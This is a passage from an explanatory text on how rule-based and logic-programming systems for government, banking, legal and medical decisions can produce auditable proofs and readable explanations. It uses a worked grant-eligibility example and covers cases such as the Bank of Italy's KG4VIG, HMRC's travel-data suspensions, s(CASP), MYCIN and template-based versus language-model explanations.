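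The recovered proof shows that the decision follows from the approved rules, but the engine didn't follow that proof's steps when it made the decision. An agency with small cases could avoid the problem by turning the rewriting off, if its engine allows that. Otherwise it should store the rewritten program and the engine's own proof along with the recovered proof.

### Justifications in ontologies

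Reasoners for the ontology language OWL usually explain a conclusion with a justification, a minimal set of statements that together imply it. If any statement is removed, the rest no longer imply the conclusion. These statements, called axioms, include definitions as well as facts.

The car park among Alma's holdings, which the reasoner takes for a company, is a simple example. The justification consists of two axioms:

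- Alma owns the car park.
- Anything that someone owns is a company.

Either the entry or the definition must be wrong, and a person has to decide which. The agency could delete the entry or relax the definition. If the register also listed the car park as a subsidiary, and the ontology classed subsidiaries as companies, the conclusion would have a second justification. The agency would then have to change something in each justification to remove the conclusion.

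A program can find a justification with any reasoner that can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of axioms. It starts with all the axioms and removes them one at a time, putting an axiom back only if the conclusion no longer follows. The axioms left at the end form a justification. To look for another, the program removes one of these axioms from the full ontology and starts again. A conclusion may have exponentially many justifications, as with proofs in Datalog.

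A justification doesn't show the steps from the axioms to the conclusion. With two axioms the steps are obvious, but with 15 even a specialist may struggle to see why the conclusion follows. However, a justification can include definitions as well as data. Provenance polynomials normally use letters only for facts, so they would lead an auditor to the car park entry but not to the careless definition.

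### Integrated ownership at the Bank of Italy

The Bank of Italy uses Vadalog in a supervision system called KG4VIG. *Datalog-based Reasoning for Banking Supervision*, by Bellomarini, Bernardini and colleagues, describes one of the system's tasks, computing integrated ownership, which is the total share of one company that another owns directly and indirectly. Unlike control, integrated ownership is calculated by multiplying the shares along each chain and adding the results, so Alma's integrated ownership of Corda is 30% + 60% × 25% = 45%, although Alma commands 55% of the shares.

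The calculation gets harder when companies own shares in each other. In an example from Bellomarini and colleagues, company *a* owns 30% of *b*, *c* owns the other 70% of *b*, and *b* owns all of *c*. Through *b*, *a* also holds 30% of *c*, which gives it another 0.3 × 0.7 of *b*, and each further round adds 70% of the previous amount. The total is 0.3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1, so *a* in effect owns all of *b* with a direct stake of 30%.

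A known matrix formula handles all such circles at once. If *W* is the table of direct shareholdings and *I* is the identity matrix, then:

```
integrated ownership = D⁻¹ (I − W)⁻¹ W
where D contains only the diagonal of (I − W)⁻¹
```

The inverse adds up chains of every length, and *D* corrects for chains that pass through the starting company again. But the Bank's graph has about 182 million nodes, so a full table would have about 33 quadrillion entries, too many to fit in memory.

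KG4VIG therefore splits the work, first finding the strongly connected components, groups whose members can all reach one another along shareholdings. There are about 64,000 of them, the largest with around 1,000 members and the rest with fewer than 50. (Groups of this size can't add up to 182 million nodes, so the count must leave out companies that aren't part of any circle.) The system applies the matrix formula to each component separately, using NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Six Vadalog rules then combine the results across components. The run takes about 3 hours on a computer cluster.

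The paper works through the share of another company, *d*, that *c* owns. Company *c* owns 10% of *d* directly, and *b* owns 50% of *d*. The matrix step has already found that *c*'s integrated ownership of *b* is 0.7 and that 0.4 of any stake in *d* comes back to *d* through a circle of its own. One rule handles the direct stake and another the route through *b*:

```
direct:      0.1 / (1 − 0.4)        = 0.17
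through b:   0.7 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.4)  = 0.58
total:                                0.75
```

Analysts can open the ownership graph one step at a time in a web application, which uses solid lines for recorded relations and dashed lines for derived ones. Bellomarini and colleagues present the system as explainable because the display shows each step of the calculation "as computed by Vadalog".

That leaves out the steps that NumPy computed. A proof of the 0.75 starts from four numbers. The 0.1 and the 0.5 are recorded shareholdings that an auditor can trace to a source. The 0.7 and the 0.4 are results of the matrix calculation, but the rules treat them as recorded facts. The 0.7 is easy to check here because it is *c*'s direct stake in *b*. The 0.4 depends on shareholdings among *d* and two other companies, and none of those shareholdings appear in the proof. If one of them were wrong, the auditor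 could follow the proof back only to the 0.4. In the component with 1,000 members, a single number may depend on thousands of shareholdings.

The paper doesn't describe a record of this step, but the Bank could keep one. For each component, it would store the table of shareholdings with their sources, the software version and the resulting inverse. An auditor could then check the inverse without recomputing it, by multiplying it by *I* − *W* and checking that the product is the identity matrix, apart from rounding. The check would confirm the 0.4, and the table would show every shareholding that might have influenced it. The analyst still wouldn't have a short chain of reasons, because the number depends on all the shareholdings in the circle at once.

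## Handling exceptions, missing facts and discretion

The proof of Alma's refusal starts only from recorded facts. Dorn's approval also depends on the agency having looked for a tax debt and found none. Legal decisions often depend on the absence of a fact, because most legal rules have exceptions.

### Rules with exceptions

Legislation often states a general rule and lists the exceptions afterwards, sometimes many sections later. If officials had to disprove every possible exception before applying a rule, they could finish few cases. With negation as failure, the engine applies the general rule unless it can prove that an exception holds.

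gauntlet173, in *Explainable Legal AI in s(CASP)*, gives a small example from Alberta's Covid-19 rules, which made working from home mandatory unless the employer needed the worker on site. The program knows that Jason is a worker and has no record that anyone needs him on site, so it concludes that he must work from home. If his employer later records such a need, the conclusion disappears. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

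Whoever encodes a law has to attach each exception to the rules it limits. The British Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State deprive people of citizenship in certain situations, but only if the minister is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski considers encoding that limit as a separate rule, "if the minister has deprived a person of citizenship, he is satisfied". The engine would then infer from every deprivation that the minister had been satisfied, so the rule would not prevent any deprivation. Kowalski instead makes the minister's being satisfied a condition of each rule that permits deprivation.

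Sometimes two authorities conflict and neither is written as an exception to the other. Lawyers then prefer the specific rule to the general one, the higher authority to the lower, and the later to the earlier. These principles can also conflict. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026), which encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code, gives an example. Italy's highest criminal court classed neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a court in Bari classed it as mere pain in 2022. The classification affects whether causing neck pain counts as the crime of personal injury. The Bari ruling is later but the other court is higher, so the program reports a contradiction and leaves the user to resolve it.

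### The day the tax data failed

Suppose that Dorn owes 14,000 euros in tax and has no payment plan. The tax office has recorded the debt, but its data feed to the agency failed on the day of the decision and nobody noticed. The engine approves the grant with this proof, in which stars again mark recorded facts:

```
eligible(dorn)                       12 < 50
├─ headcount(dorn, 12)
│  ├─ group(dorn, dorn)
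│  │  └─ employees(dorn, 12) *
│  └─ employees(dorn, 12) *
└─ not excluded(dorn)                no tax debt found
```

The proof is valid. Negation as failure allows the last step because the attempt to show an exclusion failed. A replay on the stored facts would approve Dorn again. The mistake is the closed-world assumption, which was false that day and doesn't appear in the proof.

The headcount depends on the same assumption, although the rule contains no "not". If the company register had left out a subsidiary with 40 employees, the engine would still count 12. Alma's refusal is safer in this respect, because adding a missing shareholding or staff record could only raise its count of 53 employees.

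The missing record helped Dorn, but missing records can also cost people money they are owed. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, used airline data to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother in Belfast who flew to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. There are no passport checks on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return, and HMRC stopped her benefit.

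The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. By then, HMRC was letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have raised the figure. Some claimants had cancelled their trips, and others had returned by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover. In a pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. HMRC dropped this check because the temporary staff on the full scheme lacked the experience to do it.

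HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend each payment. But human review offers little protection when the reviewer sees only the same incomplete data.

### Three ways to handle a missing fact

The agency can separate "known to be false" from "not recorded" by using s(CASP)'s second kind of negation, classical negation, which is written with a minus sign. If the approval rule required `-owes_tax(dorn)`, the agency would need a statement from the tax office that Dorn owes no tax, and a failed data feed would not satisfy that condition.

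One sentence of the British Nationality Act requires both kinds of negation. It treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown", which Sergot and colleagues first wrote as "not [the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent]". If both negations mean failure to prove, an infant with unknown parents is denied citizenship, because the program can't prove that a parent qualifies and so concludes that neither does. The act is meant to grant citizenship in this case, so the inner "not" has to mean that someone has shown that neither parent qualifies.

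The distinction doesn't always change the result. Theseider Dupré points out in *Explainable Answer Set Programming for Legal Decision Support* that when the side that must prove a claim offers no proof, the decision should go ahead as if the claim were false. Whoever encodes the rules therefore has to find out who must prove what before choosing which kind of negation to use.

Asking the tax office for a statement about every applicant may be too slow. The agency could instead require each source to state that its data is complete. Kowalski proposed a similar safeguard for legal definitions, under which the engine may use negation as failure on a term only after someone has declared that the program contains every rule for it. For the grant scheme, the decision rules would become:

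```
data_ok       :- complete(shareholdings), complete(staff),
                 complete(tax_debts), complete(payment_plans).

eligible(X)   :- headcount(X, T), T < 50, data_ok, not excluded(X).
ineligible(X) :- headcount(X, T), T >= 50.
ineligible(X) :- data_ok, excluded(X).
refer(X)      :- headcount(X, T), T < 50, not data_ok.
```

The tax office would supply `complete(tax_debts)` with each delivery, for example as a signed count of the records up to a given date. On the day the feed failed, this statement would have been missing, so the engine would have sent Dorn's file to a person. The last rule also uses negation as failure, but here a missing record leads only to a manual check. Payment plans are on the list because the agency would refuse a firm that qualifies if the record of its plan were lost.

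HMRC made similar changes when it restarted its scheme in March 2026. It restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail data, left out Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and gave people a month to reply before it suspended anything.

### Proving that an exception doesn't apply

Even with complete data, a case officer learns very little from the line `not excluded(dorn)`. Ordinary Prolog reaches this result when its search for a proof of `excluded(dorn)` fails, so there are no successful steps to print. The line would look the same for a firm with no debt, a firm that owes 3,000 euros and a firm that owes 14,000 euros but has a payment plan.

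s(CASP) solves this by writing rules for the negation of each predicate. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, call them dual rules. The software starts from the agency's exclusion rule:

```
excluded(X) :- tax_debt(X, D), D > 10000, not payment_plan(X).
```

It assumes that this is the only way to be excluded, which turns "if" into "if and only if". It then negates both sides. A firm is not excluded if, for every amount D, at least one of the three conditions fails. Each way of failing becomes a rule (the names here are simpler than the ones s(CASP) generates):

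```
not excluded(X) :- forall(D, clear(X, D)).

clear(X, D) :- not tax_debt(X, D).
clear(X, D) :- tax_debt(X, D), D =< 10000.
clear(X, D) :- tax_debt(X, D), D > 10000, payment_plan(X).
```

The later rules repeat the conditions that held, so that the engine doesn't search the same ground twice. It can now prove "not excluded" by finding a rule that applies, as it would for any other conclusion, and the proof shows which one it was. If the programmer supplies a phrase for each predicate, s(CASP) can put the proof into English. For Dorn and for Esk, an invented firm with a payment plan, the relevant parts might read:

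```
there is no evidence that Dorn is excluded, because
    there is no evidence that Dorn has a tax debt.

there is no evidence that Esk is excluded, because
    Esk has a tax debt of 14000, and
    Esk has a payment plan.
```

The software's standard wording for negation as failure is "there is no evidence that". Unlike Logical English, the software reserves "it is not the case that" for classical negation. The wording about Dorn is accurate even on the day the feed failed, and it might prompt an officer to ask whether the tax data had arrived. But the officer would see the same sentence in every file without a debt and would probably stop noticing it, so the completeness check is still necessary.

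Arias and colleagues tested the explanations on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure, based on about 80 pages of medical guidelines. When the program recommended ACE inhibitors, the explanation showed that it had found no evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema, either of which would make the drugs dangerous. A doctor can check both with the patient. Producing explanations added at most 15% to the running time. Another tool, xclingo, gave no reasons for negated conditions.

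These proofs contain steps that no lawyer approved, as also happens when a Datalog engine rewrites its rules. According to *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, soundness depends on the dual rules, the automatically added consistency checks and the search procedure together.

### When the rules allow several answers

Suppose the agency runs a regional and a national grant and no firm may receive both:

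```
regional(X) :- small(X), not national(X).
national(X) :- small(X), not regional(X).
```

Dorn is small, so it should get one of the grants, but the rules don't settle which. Plain Prolog would loop forever on these rules. Answer set programming, the branch of logic programming that includes s(CASP), handles them with stable models. A set of statements is a stable model if the rules derive exactly that set when we assume everything outside it is false.

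To test a candidate set, we delete every rule with a condition "not A" where A is in the set. We then drop the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and derive everything that follows. If the result is the original set, that set is a stable model. In one candidate, Dorn is small and gets the regional grant. We delete the second rule because it requires that Dorn not have the regional grant. The first rule becomes "regional if small", which yields exactly the candidate, so the set is stable. By symmetry, the set with the national grant is also stable. The set with both grants fails the test because we delete both rules and can then derive neither grant.

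A program can also have no stable model. If a start-up grant is open only to firms that receive "no grant from the agency", and the start-up grant itself counts as one, a small firm qualifies exactly when it doesn't. One such rule leaves the whole program without a stable model, so strictly speaking it has no answer for any firm. s(CASP) looks for rules that contradict themselves and adds checks for them, but Dovier and colleagues warn that it may still return answers from a program with no stable model. An agency could guard against this by running its rules through a conventional solver, which computes complete models, before putting them into use.

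The original grant program has only one stable model, because no conclusion in it depends on its own negation. When a program has several stable models, Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can reasonably accept what holds in all of them (cautious reasoning). A conclusion that holds in only some models (brave reasoning) needs further analysis. An agency could follow the same policy by deciding automatically only when every model gives the same result.

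This also helps with missing facts. Suppose nobody knows whether Alma has a tax debt. The program can generate one model with the debt and one without. It refuses the grant in both because Alma's group has 53 employees, so nobody needs to find the missing record.

A program can also represent a vague term by generating several models. *Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2022) uses a regulation about small rooms. A room under 10 square metres is small and one over 20 is not. If the size is in between or unknown, the program creates one model in which the room is small and another in which it isn't. In the Italian program, how tightly an object was attached to the victim's body helps to distinguish robbery from theft by snatching. The legal code doesn't define degrees of tightness, so the program generates a model for each level. If a photograph shows a gap between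 a handbag and its owner's waist, the user adds that fact and the program eliminates the models with a tight fit.

### School places in Madrid

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to officials' discretion. Their system, s(LAW), runs on s(CASP) and encodes criteria for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. In their encoding, a student must meet one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby. Students moving from a non-bilingual school to a bilingual section also need an English certificate.

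"Nearby" normally means in the same school district, but the authorities can reassign students across districts in cases of force majeure, which the rules don't define in advance. The program therefore has two rules, like those for the regional and national grants, that create one model with force majeure and one without. A school may also add its own criterion. The program checks that the criterion serves the purpose of the law and isn't unlawful, then creates one model in which the school applies it and one in which it doesn't. The program also creates two models when a document is missing.

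The test consisted of six sample students:

| Student | Situation | s(LAW)'s answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | Yes | Recorded facts |
| 2 | The same, but no English certificate | No | The missing certificate |
| 3 | Large family, English certificate, lives in another district | Yes | Force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling at the school; income benefit and certificate unconfirmed | Yes | Both documents being valid |
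| 5 | Foreign student who meets no other criterion | Yes | The school applying its own criterion for foreign students |
| 6 | Member of a particular ethnic group who meets no other criterion | No | The school's criterion being racial discrimination |

The system gave the answers its designers expected. But it uses brave reasoning, which means it answers "yes" if it finds at least one model in which the student gets a place. An official who read only the answers would see no difference between student 1, who meets every requirement, and student 4, whose papers nobody has confirmed. The explanations do mark each assumption with "it is assumed that". To be certain that a student gets a place, the official should also ask whether the student can fail to get one. For student 4, the answer to that question is also "yes".

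When a school has more applicants than places, real admissions also depend on points, which Arias and colleagues left for future work. They report no comparison with real admissions decisions.

A more basic objection is that the program lists the lawful options but can't choose between them. It can establish that a school may favour foreign students, but not whether it should. Arias and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and want to automate the part of the procedure that the law fixes and present the lawful options, with reasons, to the body that has the power to choose. They note that most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions where officials have discretion. Under Spanish law, judges can review whether the right body acted, followed the procedure and got the facts right, but not why it preferred one lawful option to another.

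The official's decision should be recorded as a fact, with the official's name and the date. The British Nationality Act, for example, lets the minister extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the minister decides to extend it. The proof then shows that the result depends on a person's decision, and an auditor can ask that person for reasons.

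Software may be able to test the reasons given for a discretionary decision. *Explaining Discretionary Judicial Decisions Using Answer Set Programming* (Dik, 2025) encodes the facts of a child custody case and the judge's stated evaluation of them. The method shows what weight the judge implicitly gave each factor, whether the reasoning can support the outcome, and, if not, which other weights would make it do so.

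### Why not, and what would change the result

A refused applicant usually wants to know why. Dual rules let a system answer this as an ordinary query. When Arias and colleagues asked s(LAW) why student 2 does not get a place, its explanation was that the student meets a common and a specific requirement but falls under the exception for bilingual sections, because there is no evidence of the English certificate. It had also checked the school's own criteria, and none of them helped.

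The dual rules also show how an applicant could get a different result. The three `clear` rules list every way to avoid exclusion for a tax debt: having no debt, owing at most 10,000 euros or having a payment plan. If Dorn's debt had been on file, Dorn could have avoided exclusion by paying off 4,000 euros or agreeing a payment plan.

When a decision depends on many facts, a solver can search for the ones that matter. Theseider Dupré applies this to rules on when the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation of the right to a fair trial. A lawyer enters the established facts, leaves the rest open and requires the result to be "violation". Each model the solver returns is a set of facts that would produce this result, which gives the lawyer a list of things to prove.

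Some of the answers will be useless. A search on Alma's case would show that Alma could qualify with a slightly smaller staff or if Birk sold some of its shares in Corda, but also that Alma would have qualified if it had never bought Birk. The agency has to specify which facts the solver can treat as changeable, and it should look for the smallest changes first. It may also not want to suggest selling shares only to get round the size limit.

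### Degrees of belief

Some systems record a degree of belief in each fact instead of marking it true, false or unknown. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1. If two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, it combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This formula was easy to compute, but it agrees with probability theory only under strong independence assumptions. If both rules relied on the same laboratory test, MYCIN in effect counted the test twice.

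Probabilistic logic programs have a clearer basis. In languages such as ProbLog, the programmer attaches a probability to each uncertain fact. Suppose that Corda's shareholder list is old and the agency thinks each entry has a 90% chance of still being right:

```
0.9::owns(alma, corda, 30).
0.9::owns(birk, corda, 25).
```

In principle, the engine considers every combination of true and false facts, applies the rules to each, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the conclusion follows. Alma controls Corda only if both entries are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agency therefore gets an 81% probability that Alma is too large for the grant.

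Alma would find this much harder to dispute than the original proof. It can challenge the claim that Birk owns 25% of Corda by producing a contract showing that Birk sold the shares. To challenge a probability of 0.9, Alma would have to argue that the right number is, for example, 0.7, and there may be no document that could settle the matter. The calculation also treats the two entries as independent, although both come from the same old list. If they were always right or wrong together, the probability would be 90%, not 81%. An agency that refused grants at 85% or more would approve Alma on the first assumption and refuse it on the second.

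The 85% threshold would need its own legal basis, which the grant scheme does not provide. The scheme excludes firms that have too many employees, and a high probability of having too many does not meet that condition. A score from a learned model raises similar problems when a rule uses it as a condition. An agency can more safely use such probabilities to choose which files a person should check. In Alma's case, for example, that person could ask Corda for a current shareholder list before the agency decides.

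## Turning a proof into an explanation people can use

Alma's owner and the officer who checks the file both need to understand why the agency refused the grant. The proof contains the reasons, but in 20 lines of code. Programmers have been turning such proofs into readable answers since the 1970s, and they soon found that translating each step into English wasn't enough.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

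MYCIN advised doctors on infections and asked them questions as it worked, to which they could reply WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor replies WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. It explains that it has already established the organism's shape, its reaction to a stain and its need for oxygen, and that if the infection was not caught in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria.

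A second WHY goes up a level, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism, while HOW goes down. When the doctor asks how MYCIN knows the result of the stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

To explain its reasoning, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals. For every rule it tried, the tree recorded whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by showing which conditions had failed in the rules that lead to it. Producing these explanations in English took little extra work, because programmers built all the rules from 60 basic functions and wrote one phrase with blanks for each function. A new rule usually needed no new text.

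Similarly, if an officer asked why the grant system needed Corda's shareholder list, it could respond that Birk's stake might take Alma's total above 50%.

### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and was surprised by how little its explanations helped them. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) points out that the rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could only repeat the rule. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking the rule.

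MYCIN couldn't explain the order of its questions either. It looked into whether the patient had meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial because a rule listed the conditions in that order, and the person who wrote the rule had not recorded why. When several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order.

William Swartout found similar gaps in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run it and ask their questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't explain this, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

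The program produced its explanations by translating its own code, so they were full of bookkeeping. In an example from *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981), the explanation describes adding a thyroid condition to the program's "reasons of reduction" and setting a factor to 0.67, but never states plainly that the program is going to lower the dose. The programmer knew the medical reasons for these steps, but the program ran without them.

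### Storing the reason with the rule

Swartout's solution was a system called XPLAIN. He gave it causal facts, for example that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and general principles, such as lowering the dose for a patient whose condition makes the drug's harmful effects worse. XPLAIN applied the principles to the facts to write large parts of the dosing program, and recorded where each step came from.

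If a doctor asks why the new program needs the patient's potassium level, the program's explanation is that low potassium and digitalis can both cause the dangerous rhythm, so it lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and refers back to potassium. The principles also mark bookkeeping steps, which the explanations leave out.

A legal rule needs a different kind of reason from a medical one. Clancey observed that when a rule rests on a definition, it is usually enough to say so. Under the scheme's definition, Alma controls a company if it commands more than 50% of the shares, so the agency can justify that rule by citing the clause. Where the text left a choice, as it did on part-timers, the agency also needs to explain the choice, and it can use the encoders' note to do so.

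Such notes can go out of date. Swartout warned that programmers who store explanations as ready-made text can change the code and forget to update the text. XPLAIN was less prone to this because its program and explanations came from the same facts and principles. An agency that writes its rules by hand could give each rule and its note matching version numbers, and refuse to load a rule if its note has an older number.

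Clancey later became more cautious about what these reasons prove. In the 1970s his group thought they objectively documented why a rule was correct. By Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he would have called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers see why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it. The same caution applies to law, since a note explaining Robodebt's averaging rule could not have made it lawful.

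### From twenty lines to eleven

The grant agency first has to decide who will read the explanation. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* argues that a system should keep a model of each user when users differ in knowledge or goals. That might suit a doctor who consults the same program every week. The agency knows little about its applicants and would have to collect more data to model them, so it is probably better off writing one version for each type of reader.

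The next step is to remove what the reader takes for granted. Three lines of Alma's proof only establish that a company belongs to the group, which is obvious once the reader knows that Alma controls it. Another three restate a direct shareholding as a `holds` fact, which only the engine needs. Removing these six lines leaves 14.

The proof that Alma controls Birk and Alma's staff number are both repeated. Showing each only once removes three more lines and leaves 11, which are the six recorded facts and five conclusions. The conclusion that Alma commands Birk's 25% of Corda should stay, because it is probably the step that Alma's owner least expects.

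Some traces also contain facts that made no difference to the result. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trader's order is valid if the market isn't closed at that moment. The trader buys at time 1 and the market closes at time 5. The order would have been accepted even without the closure, but the paper's diagram still has an arrow from the closure to the acceptance, so a reader would look for a connection that doesn't exist. In Alma's case, removing any one of the six facts would bring the headcount below 50, so all six belong in the explanation.

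Pruning can remove steps that readers need. If the routine-looking line "no tax debt found" were pruned from Dorn's approval, nobody could tell that the approval relied on a missing record. A safe policy is to prune only intermediate conclusions and keep every recorded fact and every step that relies on a missing record.

Each remaining step then needs its source, which is a clause for a rule and a register or document for a fact. Finally, the agency adds the smallest change that would have reversed the result, along the lines the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A program can look for it by changing one fact at a time and running the rules again:

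| Change | New result |
|---|---|
| Birk's share of Corda falls from 25% to 20% | Alma doesn't control Corda; 38 employees |
| Alma's share of Corda falls from 30% to 25% | Alma doesn't control Corda; 38 employees |
| Alma's share of Birk falls from 60% to 50% | Alma controls neither company; 20 employees |
| Any of the three companies has four fewer employees | 49 employees |

Percentage points and employees have no common scale, so the agency has to choose which change counts as the smallest. Birk's share is a good choice for the letter, because the owner can easily prove a sale. The letter should also phrase the change as a hypothetical about the past ("if Birk had held 20%"), so that it doesn't read as advice to sell.

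### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose that the agency decided the case on 16 March 2026, using register data loaded on 2 February, and that clauses 1 to 3 of the scheme contain the size limit, the rule on whose staff to count and the definition of control. The letter to Alma could say:

> We have refused your application because your firm counts as having 53 employees, and the grant is for firms with fewer than 50 (clause 1). The count includes your own staff and the staff of every company you control (clause 2). We counted 20 at Alma, 18 at Birk and 15 at Corda. You control a company if you hold more than 50% of its shares, including shares held by other companies you control (clause 3). You own 60% of Birk. You own 30% of Corda and Birk owns another 25%, which makes 55%. If Birk had held 20% of Corda, you would not control Corda and would count 38 employees. Our shareholding figures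 come from the company register as we received it on 2 February 2026. If any figure in this letter was wrong on the day of our decision, you can send us evidence and we will look at your application again.

The letter doesn't promise that Alma would have got the grant with 38 employees. The headcount was enough to refuse the grant, so the proof of the refusal contains nothing about tax debts, and the agency would still have to check them.

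The case officer's version can be shorter, because the officer knows the scheme:

> The proposed decision is to refuse, based on a headcount of 53. The first fact to check is Birk's 25% stake in Corda. It brings Alma's total to 55%, and if that total is 50% or less, the headcount drops to 38. The register data is six weeks old. Corda's shareholder list identifies Birk by registration number. The result would also change if Alma's 60% stake in Birk were 50% or less, or if the staff total were too high by at least four, but these errors are less likely to matter. The result does not depend on tax debts or payment plans.

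For the auditor, the same facts and steps go into a searchable record:

```
decision  ineligible(alma)                2026-03-16
versions  rules 3, engine 5.1, mapping 4

F1  employees(alma, 20)           employment register, extract 9
F2  employees(birk, 18)           employment register, extract 9
F3  employees(corda, 15)          employment register, extract 9
F4  owns(alma, birk, 60)          company register, extract 12
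F5  owns(alma, corda, 30)         company register, extract 12
F6  owns(birk, corda, 25)         company register, extract 12

S1  controls(alma, birk)          clause 3  from F4
S2  holds(alma, birk, corda, 25)  clause 3  from S1, F6
S3  controls(alma, corda)         clause 3  from F5, S2
S4  headcount(alma, 53)           clause 2  from F1, F2, F3, S1, S3
S5  ineligible(alma)              clause 1  from S4

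changed   F6 = 20 gives headcount(alma, 38)
```

The full proof stays in the reasoning trail, in case the auditor suspects that the shortening removed something important.

All three versions come from the same 11 lines, which makes it hard for them to contradict one another.

### Templates or a language model

The agency can produce these texts by filling in fixed sentences or by having a language model write them. The researchers who work on Vadalog, the Bank of Italy's engine, have tried both.

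*Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, by Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, describes their first system. An analyst clicks on a relation in an ownership graph or types a question, such as why company A controls company C. For a typed question, a language model identifies the relation the analyst means, and the software checks that the engine derived it. A program then goes through the proof and writes a sentence of the form "Since …, then …" for each step, using a glossary with one phrase per relation. Finally, the language model rewrites the text to make it more readable. The researchers used Llama 2-70B and ran it on their own servers to keep the data confidential.

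In the published example, A owns 56% of B, and B owns 62% of C. The program's version has four stiff sentences and includes twice that the share is higher than 50%. The model's version is shorter and reads better, but it mentions the 50% threshold only in the sentence about C. For B, the wording is only that A's 56% "translates to its control". The model's version also describes A as "effectively" controlling C, a qualification that isn't in the rules.

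Baldazzi and colleagues describe the rewritten reports as "highly accurate in content" but give no measurements. Omitting the threshold is harmless here because the reader can pick it up from the last sentence. In Alma's letter, omitting it would hide that a slightly smaller stake would have changed the result. The instruction to the model also called for readability but didn't require it to keep every fact.

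Five of the six researchers then developed an alternative that doesn't need a language model. *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to analyse the rules before any case arrives and derive a finite set of reasoning patterns from them. Each pattern captures one way the rules connect, and the system uses the patterns to write the explanations.

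A finite set can be enough even though proofs have no maximum length, because a long proof uses the same few rules again and again. For the control rules in the grant scheme, three templates would probably do:

```
{X} controls {Y} because it owns {S}% of it.

{X} controls {Y} because companies it controls own
{list of companies and shares}, which makes {total}%.

{X} controls {Y} because it owns {S}% itself and companies
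it controls own {list of companies and shares},
which makes {total}%.
```

The first explains Alma's control of Birk, and the third explains Alma's control of Corda. A chain of ten companies would need more sentences but no new templates.

Colombo and colleagues found their explanations comparable in quality to text from language models. They say that their method guarantees correct and complete explanations, whereas the language models' versions could omit critical information. The guarantee makes sense, because a template with a slot for every fact can't drop one. But it covers only the match between the text and the proof. If someone writes "at least 50%" in a template where the rule says "more than 50%", every letter that uses the template will be wrong.

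Even so, that kind of mistake is easier to prevent, because a lawyer can read every template before the first letter goes out, which isn't possible when a language model writes new text for each case. Colombo and colleagues also argue that templates protect confidential data, since the Bank doesn't have to send it to an outside company. This is an argument against outside services more than against language models, as the earlier system ran its model in-house.

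Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models would probably leave out less. An agency that uses a current model can also automatically compare every name and number in the letter with the proof. This would catch a missing 25%, but not a letter that wrongly says Corda owns 25% of Birk, because the names and the number would all be there.

A system by Alviano and colleagues (2026) combines the two methods. Templates put each step into words, and a language model then summarises the result in a few sentences. In one example, the system explains that a cell in a number puzzle can't contain a 2 because another cell in the same row already does. The summary is pleasant to read, but the model can still drop a step when summarising.

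Templates are better for the grant scheme because it has few rules and the letter has legal consequences. A language model would be more useful for answering an applicant's follow-up questions, provided each answer links to the proof step it relies on.

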